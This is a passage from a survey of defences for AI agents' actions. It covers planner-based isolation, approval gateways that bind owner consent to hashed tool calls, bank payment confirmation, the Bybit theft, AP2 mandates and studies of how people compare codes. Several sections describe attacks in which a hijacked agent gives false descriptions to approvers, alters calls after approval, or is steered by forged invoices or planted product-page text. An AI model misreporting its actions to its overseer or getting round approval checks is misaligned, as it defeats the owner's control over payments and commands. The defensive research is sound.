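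Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, are more optimistic about planning ahead. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface, where the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and programs that are already open. The planner's programs averaged 40 branches, about half of which never ran. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 57% of its undefended performance with five attempts at each task, but only 28% with one. They conclude that many tasks depend less on outside data than they appear to, but agree that planning ahead cannot work when untrusted text specifies the steps.

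More branches also give an attacker more options. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker misleads the model that reads the screen so that the program takes a legitimate branch at the wrong time. For example, if the owner's plan pays overdue bills immediately and holds the rest for review, the attacker can avoid the review by marking a forged invoice "overdue".

A designer can specify what outside text may influence, rather than having the agent ignore it or obey it. *Secure-CUA* (2026) calls this bounded endorsement. For the monthly invoices, the owner could let each email supply an invoice number and an amount up to a limit, while the account number comes from the firm's own records. The forged account number would then have no effect. An attacker could still inflate the amount up to the limit, but the extra money would go to the real supplier.

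Restricting the format of the data is a weaker safeguard. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a method that hides untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. A separate model can answer questions about them, but only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. This keeps out persuasive sentences, but an attacker could still supply a false bank account number.

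The firm's records don't help with a new supplier, or with an old one that really has changed banks. In both cases, the agent needs information that only an outsider can provide. A forged invoice can look the same as a genuine one, so the firm has to get evidence from somewhere else.

### Where the pairing analogy fits

Pairing theory fits best when the attacker impersonates someone who has a key. An email in the owner's name carries no valid tag, so the gateway doesn't accept it as an instruction. If the gateway counts only signed approvals, an emailed claim that the owner has approved a payment also has no effect, whether or not the model treats it as true.

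In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's terms, keys can verify who sent a request and whether the owner authorized it, but not whether a factual claim is true, such as that a client has been waiting since Monday.

Keys can also protect part of *x*. If the firm exchanged keys with its regular suppliers and they signed their invoices, altered bank details would fail the check unless the attacker could also use the supplier's key. This is practical for a few long-standing suppliers but not for strangers. A valid signature shows only who issued the invoice. A real supplier can still bill for goods that never arrived, so the owner may want to confirm the payment as well as the instruction that led to it.

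## Confirming the exact action: what is shown and what runs

When a gateway holds a payment for approval, the owner reads a short description of it on a screen. If the owner approves, the gateway runs a tool call with a specific payee, account number and amount. The approval protects the firm only if the description matches that call and the gateway doesn't run a different one.

### What you see is what you sign

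Digital signatures have the same problem. Someone who signs an electronic contract reads text on a screen, but the software signs a string of bytes, and the two may not match. Security engineers therefore require that "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the display must accurately show what the signature covers.

This requirement depends on a *trusted path*, a connection between the person and a trusted component that other software cannot alter or imitate. Some banking devices and cryptocurrency wallets provide one through their own screens.

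*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies both ideas to agents. Many coding agents ask for approval before running a sensitive command, but the agent writes the description the user reads. Security researchers have shown in practice that attackers can falsify these dialogs. The vendors they told considered the problem outside their threat models and did not treat it as a flaw to fix.

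### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity. It requires a mediator, which is a gateway that also describes each action to the owner, and it has four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering:** The mediator bases its description on the action itself, never on the agent's account of it.
2. **Faithfulness:** The description includes every fact that matters for security, even if the command is disguised. Examples are sending data over the network, running downloaded code, reading passwords, deleting files permanently and gaining administrator rights.
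3. **Trusted path:** The owner reads the description and answers on a trusted display, out of the agent's reach.
4. **Binding to execution:** The approval permits only the action that the mediator described.

The first condition would fail if a hijacked agent described a payment to an attacker as a payment to the firm's paper supplier. The fourth would fail if the agent could change the account number after the owner had seen and approved the right one.

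In a signing device such as a hardware wallet, the attacker may control the computer, but a separate secure chip produces the display. An agent's approval text comes from the component most likely to be under attack, so the mediator has to treat that text as untrusted.

A wallet signs a transaction whose payee and amount are easy to extract, but a coding agent's action reaches the operating system as a command, a file write or a network request, perhaps encoded so that a person can't read it. The mediator has to work out what the action would do without relying on the agent to explain it.

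No program can do that for every command, so Weng also defines a weaker version of the second condition. The mediator must report every relevant fact it can extract. If it cannot classify an action, it must mark the action as impossible to inspect and must not present it as safe. The goal is to prevent *silent passes*, which are harmful actions that run without any warning or question to the owner.

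### How the mediator works

Suppose the agent wants to run a script that tidies the firm's invoice folder. The mediator would handle the command as follows:

1. The operating system sends the command to the mediator instead of running it. The agent has no other way to run commands, change files or use the network.
2. The mediator removes filler, decodes any encoded parts and looks for the facts listed under the second condition.
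3. The command contains only the script's name, so the mediator reads the script and analyses that too. If it cannot see the script, it marks the command as impossible to inspect.
4. The mediator checks where the files came from. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, the mediator reuses its verdict from that time. If the script came from the internet, it reports that the command runs downloaded code.
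5. If the mediator can inspect everything and finds no danger, the command runs without a prompt. Otherwise, the owner sees the mediator's description, with any text from the agent labelled as untrusted.
6. The mediator ties the owner's approval to a hash of the exact command. It recomputes the hash before running anything under that approval, and refuses if the two hashes differ.

Weng built the analysis, the description and the hash check in about 500 lines of Python. The analysis takes 0.056 milliseconds on average. Step 1 and the trusted path exist only in the specification, and Weng built the prototype assuming that both work.

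### Silent passes and the list of trusted tools

To test the prototype on attacks that someone else had written, Weng took 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them, naming a specific danger in 405 and marking another 792 as impossible to inspect. It silently passed the other 10.0%.

A second catalogue, tldr-pages, contains everyday examples of using command-line tools. Of its 28,798 commands, the prototype marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect. It would have prompted the owner for 95.9%, including some with real consequences, such as deleting files.

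Both results depend on a list of trusted tools. A command that uses a listed tool can run without a prompt if the mediator finds nothing dangerous in it. All 133 silent passes used a listed tool, and most wrote to temporary folders that the prototype treated as harmless. Among the ordinary commands, by far the most common reason for marking one as impossible to inspect was that its tool was not on the list.

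Removing tools from the list would therefore reduce the silent passes but interrupt the owner even more often. Adding tools would reduce the interruptions but increase the silent passes, since an attacker can abuse a trusted tool. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands before they run can adjust this trade-off but cannot avoid it. Checking for writes to sensitive locations and making a few related changes to the analysis did cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, but going much further would probably require monitoring programs while they run.

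The figures also suggest that an owner who saw this warning would have no particular reason to suspect an attack. The prototype marked about 60% of the abusive commands as impossible to inspect, compared with 87% of the ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the two catalogues cover different tools. The 87% may also overstate how often the warning would appear in daily use, because tldr-pages covers thousands of rarely used tools and most people rely on a few familiar ones.

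The prototype did better on Weng's own set of 22 attacks, with no silent passes. But Weng wrote both the attacks and the analyser, and an earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common abuses. The prototype also refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval. That result holds only if the agent has no way around the mediator, which is one of Weng's assumptions.

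### Displays built from the action

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a display of this kind for a browser agent. Decoding is easier in a browser, because a payment form usually has separate fields for the recipient and the amount. Trusted code reads these from the form the browser is about to submit, ignoring the button's label and the model's summary. It shows them in the browser's own frame, where web pages cannot draw. When the form is sent, the browser checks the recipient and amount again and stops the submission if either has changed.

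In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program simulated the user, so the results show that the card contained the information needed to refuse an attack, but not whether people would read and understand it.

The card warns the user if the original instruction did not include the recipient or the amount. "Pay this month's invoices" includes neither, so under the published rules every outside payment for that instruction would carry the warning, whether the invoice was genuine or forged.

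Display and binding protect against different attacks, and Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured them separately. Their gateway, ASU, converts each tool call into a fixed-format record of the tool, every argument and every recipient. It generates the approval card from this record and shows the card on the owner's phone. The phone then signs a value that includes a hash of the record. After approval, the gateway runs the stored record, and it refuses if the agent submits different arguments.

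The table compares ASU with two simpler designs. One gives the owner a one-time code that unlocks whatever call the agent makes. The other binds the approval to the call but lets the agent write the card. The middle column gives the success rate of attacks that change the call after approval. The last column covers attacks from AgentDojo. In these, the agent describes a harmful call as the one the user wanted, and a simulated approver compares that description with the task.

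| Type of approval | Call changed after approval | False description before approval |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | 100% | 54% |
| Card written by the agent, bound to the call | 0% | 54% |
| Card written from the call and bound to it (ASU) | 0% | 3% |

Binding stopped every change made after approval but did not prevent false descriptions. Preventing those required a card that described the action accurately. The remaining 3% were actions that the gateway's rules allowed without confirmation.

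The truthful card helped only if the approver used it. ASU also shows the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. When the simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either card. Removing the explanation lowered the success rate to 5%.

Leaving out details also let more attacks through. When descriptions were honest and the approver sometimes missed differences, a card showing only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The short card had no room for an email's subject, text or extra recipients.

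Some agents already send approval requests to another language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models in this role. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, that rate would have been about 2%.

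Moving the card to a phone made almost no difference in these experiments. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But none of the attacks took over the computer's display, so the experiments could not have shown the phone's main advantage, which is a screen the agent cannot access.

The phone signs with a *passkey*, a private key that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN. The weakness is that the passkey software does not display what it is signing, so the owner relies on a web page from the gateway to show the right card. Kodathala and colleagues used the Tamarin prover to show that an action needing approval runs only if the owner approved it, assuming that the page shows the right card, the owner decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, and the attacker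 did not register a passkey first. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

Instead of hiding the agent's explanation, a gateway can check it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, require the agent to state its purpose, the tool, the expected effect and the risk in separate fields. The gateway compares these claims with its own records. For an amount, it requires:

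*actual amount* ≤ *claimed amount* ≤ *authorized amount*

If the agent claims that a payment will be at most $500 but the call would send $5,000, the gateway blocks the call. An accurate claim gives the agent no extra authority, and if a claim is uncertain, the gateway sends the action for review. In 136 test cases that Zhu and Wang wrote, the gateway always gave the specified result and allowed none of the 96 serious contradictions. These tests show that the code follows its rules, but they don't measure how often agents would make false claims that are consistent with the gateway's records.

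### Correct codes for the wrong device or procedure

Device pairing can also fail when every code matches. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) considers a user who wants to connect a phone to a device on the desk. If an attacker controls that device, the phone may pair with a different one while the user sees the expected code and confirms it. In this attack, called *misbinding*, the code correctly verifies a key exchange, but not that the exchange was with the device the user chose.

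Internet protocols prevent similar attacks by including both parties' names in the cryptographic exchange. In pairing, this is not enough, because the user knows the device only by sight and touch. Even if the phone has the other device's authentic serial number, the user has nothing to compare it with.

Sethi and colleagues therefore defined the missing guarantee in terms of what the user intended. If two devices complete a pairing and a user physically controls at least one of them, that user must have intended to pair those two devices. The only exceptions are when the attacker controls the user or both devices. An automated checker found five ways to violate this rule in Bluetooth. In one, two honest users each tried to pair with a compromised device, and their own devices ended up paired with each other.

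As a practical remedy, they suggest that users keep a record of their devices' serial numbers. The phone would then display the authenticated serial number of the device it was pairing with, and the user could check it against the record.

They do not consider misbinding a reason to stop using Bluetooth. An attacker needs to compromise one of the devices the user has chosen, and the consequences are often minor. They can be serious, though. For example, a user trying to wipe an infected device could erase a healthy one.

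*Method confusion* is a mistake about the procedure instead of the device. One Bluetooth pairing procedure has the user compare six-digit codes, which can be public. Another has the user read a six-digit number from one device and type it into the other, and this number must stay secret. Von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues found that neither device checks which procedure the other is using (*Method Confusion Attack on Bluetooth Pairing*, 2021). An attacker who gets the two devices to follow different procedures can end up between them, able to read and alter their traffic.

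In a study with 40 participants, none noticed an attack during pairing. Thirty-seven completed the pairing, and the other three failed to connect but blamed themselves or Bluetooth.

von Tschirschnitz and colleagues proposed marking the procedure in the number itself, for example by using even numbers for comparison and odd numbers for typing. This would halve the number of possible codes to 500,000, which they considered an acceptable loss. The Bluetooth Special Interest Group, which maintains the standard, agreed that the attack worked but rejected the changes because they would cause problems with older devices.

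A later patch from another group was also vulnerable, partly because its designers had not considered an attacker who starts several pairings with the same device. Von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues (2025) describe new attacks on it in *Rediscovering Method Confusion in Proposed Security Fixes for Bluetooth*. They trace the original flaw to proving each pairing procedure secure on its own, although real devices offer several. Their replacement has two procedures, and their security proof covers devices that use both.

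### Approvals used for another action

A hijacked agent can exploit an approval in a similar way. For example, if the owner approves a payment to the paper supplier, the agent could use that approval to pay someone else. The approval is authentic, like the Bluetooth code, but the agent has applied it to an action the owner did not choose.

In one respect, agents have an easier problem than pairing. A protocol cannot include the physical device on the desk in a message, but a payment consists of data. The gateway can show the owner the account number and amount, and include both in the value that the phone signs. For ASU, that value is:

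*c* = *H*(*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

*H* is a hash function, and *h* is the hash of the action's record. The request number *id* and the random number *n* prevent reuse of an old approval. Much like the proposed mark in the Bluetooth number, the *tag* names the procedure and its version, so a signature made for another purpose does not count as an approval.

The last value, *g*, covers standing permissions. If the owner selects "allow similar" on ASU's card, *g* is the hash of the permission's exact terms, so the owner's signature distinguishes approval of one payment from approval of a series. The terms fix the recipient and account, and may let the amount vary, but only up to a limit. In one simulated attack, offering "allow similar" raised the success rate against a careless approver from 30% to 70%, because one hasty approval also covered later actions.

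Many tools for building agents lack this kind of binding. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could test binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and Google's ADK passed in part. In the other four, from LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, something other than the owner could change the action between approval and execution. Developers can close some of these gaps themselves, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused task.

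A correct hash protects only what the record contains. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) points out that an approval covering the user, tool, arguments and scope does not prevent changes outside those fields. Suppose the owner approves running a script called "pay_suppliers". If the record contains only the command, someone could edit the script afterwards without changing the record's hash. The record should include a hash of the script and of any settings file that determines whom it pays.

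The facts behind an approval can also change while the request waits. The owner may approve a payment after a colleague has paid the same invoice or withdrawn the agent's permission. Zhu and Wang require the gateway to reload the current facts and repeat all its checks after the owner answers, but they did not test this step.

Payments leave a gap similar to the one in misbinding. An owner thinks of "our paper supplier", not of an account number, so a card that accurately shows a forged number may look normal. The firm's payment records can serve the same purpose as the list of serial numbers if the card shows whether the firm has paid this account before. ASU's card does part of this by flagging recipients that are new to it.

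Several approved actions may also together do something the owner would have refused. An agent might ask to export the supplier list, then to compress a folder containing it, and then to send that folder to an outside accountant. Each card could be accurate, but the last one might show only a file name and an address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows what the pending action would complete. The last card would then show that the folder contains the supplier list. The ledger's monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe actions that ran when it was used as a gate before execution. The full log of earlier approvals contains the same evidence, but the owner would have to piece it together before answering each request.

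## What payment and wallet confirmations have shown

By 2007, banks were asking customers to confirm individual payments with a code sent to their phones, and cryptocurrency firms now do something similar with hardware wallets. Both have faced attackers who control the customer's main screen. Their experience is the closest thing to a large-scale trial of confirmation channels for agents.

### Dynamic linking

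A plain one-time code isn't tied to a particular payment, so malware on the customer's computer can use it for a different transfer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this by requiring *dynamic linking*, which ties each code to one amount and one payee. Each part of the rule has a counterpart in an agent's gateway.

| Requirement for an online payment | Counterpart for an agent's tool call |
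|---|---|
| The payer sees the amount and the payee | The owner sees every argument that matters, taken from the call itself |
| The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to | The approval covers a hash of the exact call |
| The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee | The gateway recomputes the hash before running the call |
| Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code | If the agent edits the call, it has to ask again |
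| The bank protects the payment details, and what the payer sees of them, at every stage | The owner reads the request on a trusted display |

The bank may accept a code only once. It must also block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five failures in a row. The rules don't prescribe a technology, so the code can be a one-time password or a digital signature.

The regulation lets a customer start and confirm a payment on the same phone if the bank runs its software in a separate secure environment and has a way to ensure that nobody has altered the phone. These safeguards are aimed at malware. An agent that the customer has allowed to operate the phone might get past them, because it alters nothing and presses the same buttons as the customer.

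When a customer approves several payments together, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees but, as worded, not to how the total is divided. If an attacker's account were already in the batch for a small sum, malware could increase that payment and reduce the others without changing anything the code must cover. A gateway that asks an owner to approve a month's invoices together should therefore include each payment in the hash.

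Showing the batch to the payer is also difficult. In a question published by the European Banking Authority, someone pointed out that a batch may contain so many payments that making the payer aware of every payee is impractical.

The rule is worded as if the payer chose the amount and payee when starting the transaction. Someone who types an account number and then sees it again on a phone has two chances to notice a mistake. When an agent fills in the payment, its owner may first see the account number in the confirmation.

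### Bank customers who approved altered payments

Even people who enter a payment themselves often miss a change to its details. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) studied this in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* by asking participants to make a series of transfers through a simulated online bank. For each transfer, the bank texted the participant the transaction details and an authorization code to copy into the website.

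In some transfers, the researchers changed the destination account number, as malware on the customer's computer might. The text message showed the altered number, so participants could detect the attack by comparing it with the intended one. *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), a release from Queensland University of Technology, reports that attacks succeeded in 21% of cases when five or more digits were changed and in 61% when only one was.

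The text-message channel worked as designed in all of these cases. The right person received an accurate description of the fraudulent payment and then approved it. The account numbers had only eight digits, while international account numbers can have up to 30.

A follow-up paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), proposed having the phone make the comparison. The customer photographs the payment page, and software on the phone reads the text in the photograph and checks it against the bank's message. When 12 people tried the text-reading step 60 times, it produced usable text in 49 cases. Phone cameras are much better now, so reading the text is no longer much of an obstacle.

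A more serious problem is that the photographed page may be false. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online-banking customers to pay two invoices using the same confirmation method as at their own bank. During the second payment, they secretly replaced the account number and also displayed the fraudulent details on the page that asked for the code. A majority of participants did not verify their transactions at all. Many of the others compared the details on their device with the web page, where they matched, instead of with the invoice. The phone in the earlier proposal would have made the same comparison and found no mismatch.

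An agent's chat window is like that web page. If a hijacked agent writes that it is about to pay a certain account, and the phone then shows the same account, the match is no evidence that the account is the right one. Comparing the phone with the invoice would have protected Haupert and Gabert's participants, whose invoices were genuine, but it would not protect the owner of the small firm, whose invoice is forged. The owner needs the account checked against the firm's own payment records, which the gateway can do automatically.

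### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network) in a *cold wallet*, a wallet kept offline. A smart contract, which is a program on the network, released the money only after at least three people had signed. On February 21, 2025, Bybit began a scheduled transfer from this wallet to one connected to the internet. Bybit (2025) reported that more than 400,000 ETH and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion, went to an unidentified address.

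The signers prepared and reviewed transactions in Safe{Wallet}, a web application made by another company. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, attackers infected a Safe developer's laptop and used it to get into Safe's cloud storage. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that, according to Sygnia, the security firm Bybit hired, someone had apparently added malicious code to the web application on February 19, two days before the theft.

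Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the code did:

1. It checked whether the wallet was one of its targets. For everyone else, the application worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer had reviewed.
3. It sent a different transaction to the signer's own wallet for signing.
4. It put the original details back next to the new signature before passing them on to the other signers.

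The signers therefore saw the transfer they expected, on the genuine website. Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) reproduces Bybit's first statement, which described the interface as "displaying the correct address while altering the underlying smart contract logic". CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises an account by Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last signer. Zhou checked the web address and found the data on the page correct, but signed without verifying the data on the Ledger, a hardware wallet with its own screen.

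The signers had authorized replacing the program that controlled Bybit's wallet. Ethereum has an operation called a *delegatecall*, in which one contract runs another contract's code and lets that code change the first contract's stored data. The attackers had written a contract with a function named "transfer", in the same form as an ordinary token transfer. Instead of moving money, the function overwrote the address where the wallet looked up its own program, so the wallet ran the attackers' code from then on.

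Rivas and colleagues tested how wallets other than the Ledger display the two transactions. Some hardware wallets can show the separate fields of such a request, but others show only a hash, so the user has to sign blind. On a wallet that showed the fields, the most important difference was that the operation type was 1 (delegatecall) instead of 0. The rest of the display was mostly long strings of hexadecimal characters. Even the 1 did not prove that the transaction was malicious, because Bybit had approved a legitimate delegatecall a month earlier, on January 14.

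Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who emphasizes that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful review could have prevented the theft, but they also blame a display that was hard to understand. The display seems more important for design. A signer would have had to know what a delegatecall does, look up an unfamiliar contract and work out that its "transfer" function did something else. Few people would do that for a routine transfer, and an owner asked to approve an encoded command at a gateway would have to do much the same.

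The Bybit attackers did not need to steal a key or forge a signature, and the network ran exactly the transaction that the devices had signed. Requiring three people to approve it added little protection because all three used the same compromised interface, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out. Three approvals protect better if each person learns about the transaction from a different source.

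Safe has since changed its server to reject a transaction whose details don't match its signature, which blocks step 4. The change doesn't protect the first signer, and an attacker who controls the web page can still show the other signers whatever they expect to see.

Rivas and colleagues mainly recommend a simpler wallet contract that can make transfers but cannot run arbitrary code. Every request would then have a payee and an amount that a small screen could show in plain terms. They also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against a policy. Since the contract accepted any transaction with enough valid signatures, no matter who submitted it, the service would have to act before the last person signed or hold one of the required keys.

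### Signed mandates for purchases by agents

Payment companies are now writing rules for agents that shop. The best documented set of rules is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent carries *mandates*, which are signed statements of what the user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Earlier versions used the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate, and many descriptions still do.

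Suppose the owner of the firm asks an agent to order printer paper and stays available to approve the purchase:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a *Trusted Surface*, which shows the user the purchase and obtains a signature. Both mandates are tied to a hash of the merchant's record.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a bank or a digital wallet. If its checks succeed, that company issues a credential for the payment.
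4. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which verifies that the user approved the same basket that it signed.

The design treats the agent as a potential attacker throughout. The agent handles every document, but if it changes the price or swaps the paper for a laptop, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse. These checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to agents, and the Trusted Surface must not use a language model at all.

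AP2 is less strict about where the user signs. The Trusted Surface can be any interface that the parties trust to obtain informed consent, and it doesn't have to be on a separate device. One company may play several or all of the protocol's roles. A merchant can also accept a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list in place of one from the user's own key. The merchant then knows only that the provider vouches for the user's approval, and the user has to trust that the provider's software asked for it.

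If the owner will be away, AP2 offers an *open* mandate, which sets limits instead of specifying the exact purchase. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* gives the example of a customer who wants a particular pair of sneakers for less than €250 from one shop, as soon as they go on sale. The customer signs these conditions in advance. When the sneakers appear, the agent signs the specific purchase with its own key and presents it with the open mandate. The merchant and the payment company check that the purchase falls within the limits and that the key is the one named in the mandate, so someone who copies the mandate but lacks the key cannot use it.

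These checks establish that a purchase is permitted, but not that the user wants it. If the user's mandate allows up to $300 for printer paper from any shop, an attacker can open a shop, offer poor paper at $299 and plant text on the product page that persuades the agent to buy that paper. Every check succeeds because the merchant's signature is genuine and the price is within the limit. Naming the shop in the mandate would defeat this attack, but it would also stop the agent from looking for a better price elsewhere.

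An agent could also try to make several purchases under one open mandate, each within the limit. AP2 forbids the agent to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, and recommends the shortest practical expiry time. But a hijacked agent may ignore the ban on reuse. A payment company could enforce the ban itself if it recorded which mandates had already led to a payment.

The mandates and their receipts also serve as evidence in a dispute, and AP2 says they record what the user and each company saw. But Bybit's signers left valid signatures on a transaction that none of them had knowingly approved. Alzomai and colleagues raised the same issue with text-message codes. Banks normally hold customers responsible for any payment confirmed with a code, which is unreasonable if many customers cannot use the method correctly. An owner may have an even weaker case if their agent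 spends too much but stays within a limit the owner signed.

AP2 had reached version 0.2 by late 2026, and its details may still change. According to AP2, standardization will continue in two working groups at FIDO, the industry body behind passkeys.

### Why payments are easier to confirm than other actions

Dynamic linking covers two fields, the amount and the payee. People miss changes even in those, but a phone can show both in large type. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and perhaps attachments, and one altered sentence in the body can do as much damage as a wrong address.

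Sending $500 to an account also has the same direct effect whoever requests it, and a bank can describe that effect without analysing any code. But the effect of a delegatecall, or of a command that runs a script, depends on a program stored somewhere else.

Many payments go to someone the payer has paid before, so EU rules let a bank skip the confirmation code for payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. The bank must still require full authentication when the customer creates or changes the list. In a series of equal payments to one payee, only the first needs a code. As in device pairing, the customer makes one careful check and relies on it afterwards. This works because the payee's account number still identifies the same account next month. Approving a general tool such as a command line once gives no comparable assurance, because the next command may do something entirely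 different.

Designers can give some other actions these advantages by limiting the agent's tools, much as Rivas and colleagues recommend for wallets. If the firm's agent can pay only through a tool that takes an amount and a supplier from the firm's records, the owner has just those two things to check. An owner whose agent pays by running scripts on the firm's computer is closer to the position of Bybit's signers, who could not easily tell what they were approving.

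## How reliably people check what they confirm

A 20-bit code limits an attacker to about one chance in a million, provided that the person comparing the codes notices when they differ. Sometimes people don't notice. If *s* is the chance that someone accepts two codes that don't match, and ε is the chance that the codes match by luck, the attacker succeeds with probability:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × ε

Someone who accepts one mismatch in 20 gives the attacker a 5% chance, and a 40-bit code would leave it at 5%.

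People also make the opposite mistake and reject codes that match. This is harmless, because they only have to try again, so experimenters count the two kinds of error separately.

### Comparing, choosing and copying codes

In *Usability and Security of Out-Of-Band Channels in Secure Device Pairing Protocols*, Kainda, Flechais and Roscoe (2009) asked 30 people to confirm connections between two phones in a payment app. In some methods, people compared two codes and said whether they matched. In others, they picked the matching code from a list or typed the code from one phone into the other. The table gives the results for most of the methods.

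| Method | Average time | Dangerous errors | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare numbers | 6 seconds | 0% | 3.3% |
| Compare codes of letters and digits | 6 seconds | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Compare words | 7 seconds | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Compare melodies | 24 seconds | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Choose a number from a list | 9 seconds | 10% | 10% |
| Choose a code of letters and digits from a list | 9 seconds | 20% | 30% |
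| Copy a number | 17 seconds | Not possible | 13% |
| Copy a code of letters and digits | 40 seconds | Not possible | 23% |

With 30 participants, 3.3% is one person. The observed error rate of zero for comparing numbers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

Copying a code from one phone to the other rules out the dangerous error of accepting mismatched codes, because a device makes the comparison. If an attacker is in the middle, the two phones have different codes, so the second phone rejects a code copied correctly from the first. Copying also requires the person to look at the code, whereas someone comparing codes could press "yes" without paying attention. A typing mistake will almost certainly cause only a harmless failure.

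Kainda and colleagues concluded that copying was the best compromise, though it is slow. An owner who confirmed 50 actions a day would spend about 14 minutes copying numbers, versus five minutes comparing them.

*The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) summarises other pairing experiments by Kobsa and colleagues (2009) and Uzun and colleagues (2011), who found that comparing numbers was faster than the other methods they tried, seemed easier to users and led to fewer dangerous errors. Kainda and colleagues' figures agree when limited to methods that rely on a person to spot the difference.

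### Longer codes and near matches

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp let two people check their connection by comparing a *key fingerprint*, a 60-digit number computed from their keys. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* tested whether people compare such long numbers as reliably as shorter ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 162 people to compare numbers of 20, 40 or 60 digits, arranged in groups of five. Each person compared 20 pairs on a screen that imitated two phones. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four differed in only one group, just after the middle, where earlier research suggested that people look least carefully.

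| Length | Typical time for identical pairs | Near matches accepted | People who accepted all four near matches | Identical pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 5.7 seconds | 13.2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 40 digits | 7.7 seconds | 30.9% | 22% | 2.7% |
| 60 digits | 10.7 seconds | 43.5% | 31% | 2.0% |

Dangerous errors more than tripled as the numbers grew from 20 to 60 digits, while harmless errors stayed rare. People stopped comparing as soon as they saw a difference, so they rejected completely different numbers in about three seconds at every length but had to read much further to find a single altered group.

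An attacker can exploit this by settling for a near match. Each half of the 60-digit number comes from one person's key, so an attacker impersonating one of the two people has to imitate 30 digits. An exact match would take about 2<sup>112</sup> computations. Leaving one five-digit group wrong makes the search 100,000 times shorter, and the result would still have fooled people in 43.5% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore estimate the fingerprint's effective strength at about 96 bits instead of 112.

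Even 2<sup>96</sup> computations are far beyond any real attacker, so the 60-digit fingerprint remains safe from this search. A longer fingerprint makes near matches harder to produce but also harder to notice. It lowers security only if an attacker can produce near matches anyway, or if its length leads people to skip the check.

Near matches matter much less for short pairing codes. In Vaudenay's protocol, the attacker can't search for a code that resembles the right one, so the two codes a person compares during an attack are unrelated. Two random six-digit numbers agree in at least five places about 55 times in a million. A person who always missed a one-digit difference would still limit the attacker to about one chance in 18,000.

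The main danger with a short code is that the person doesn't compare it at all. The fingerprint experiment offers some evidence of this. The researchers used the completely different pairs as an attention check and excluded 22 people, about one in eight of those who finished, for getting at least one such pair wrong. These were online workers earning $2, who had little reason to be careful, but excluding them means the published error rates leave out the people a short code protects least.

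Outside experiments, many people may never check. The same paper cites an inquiry by Gutmann at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. Staff there couldn't recall anyone ever verifying a remote server's fingerprint through a second channel.

### Login prompts and number matching

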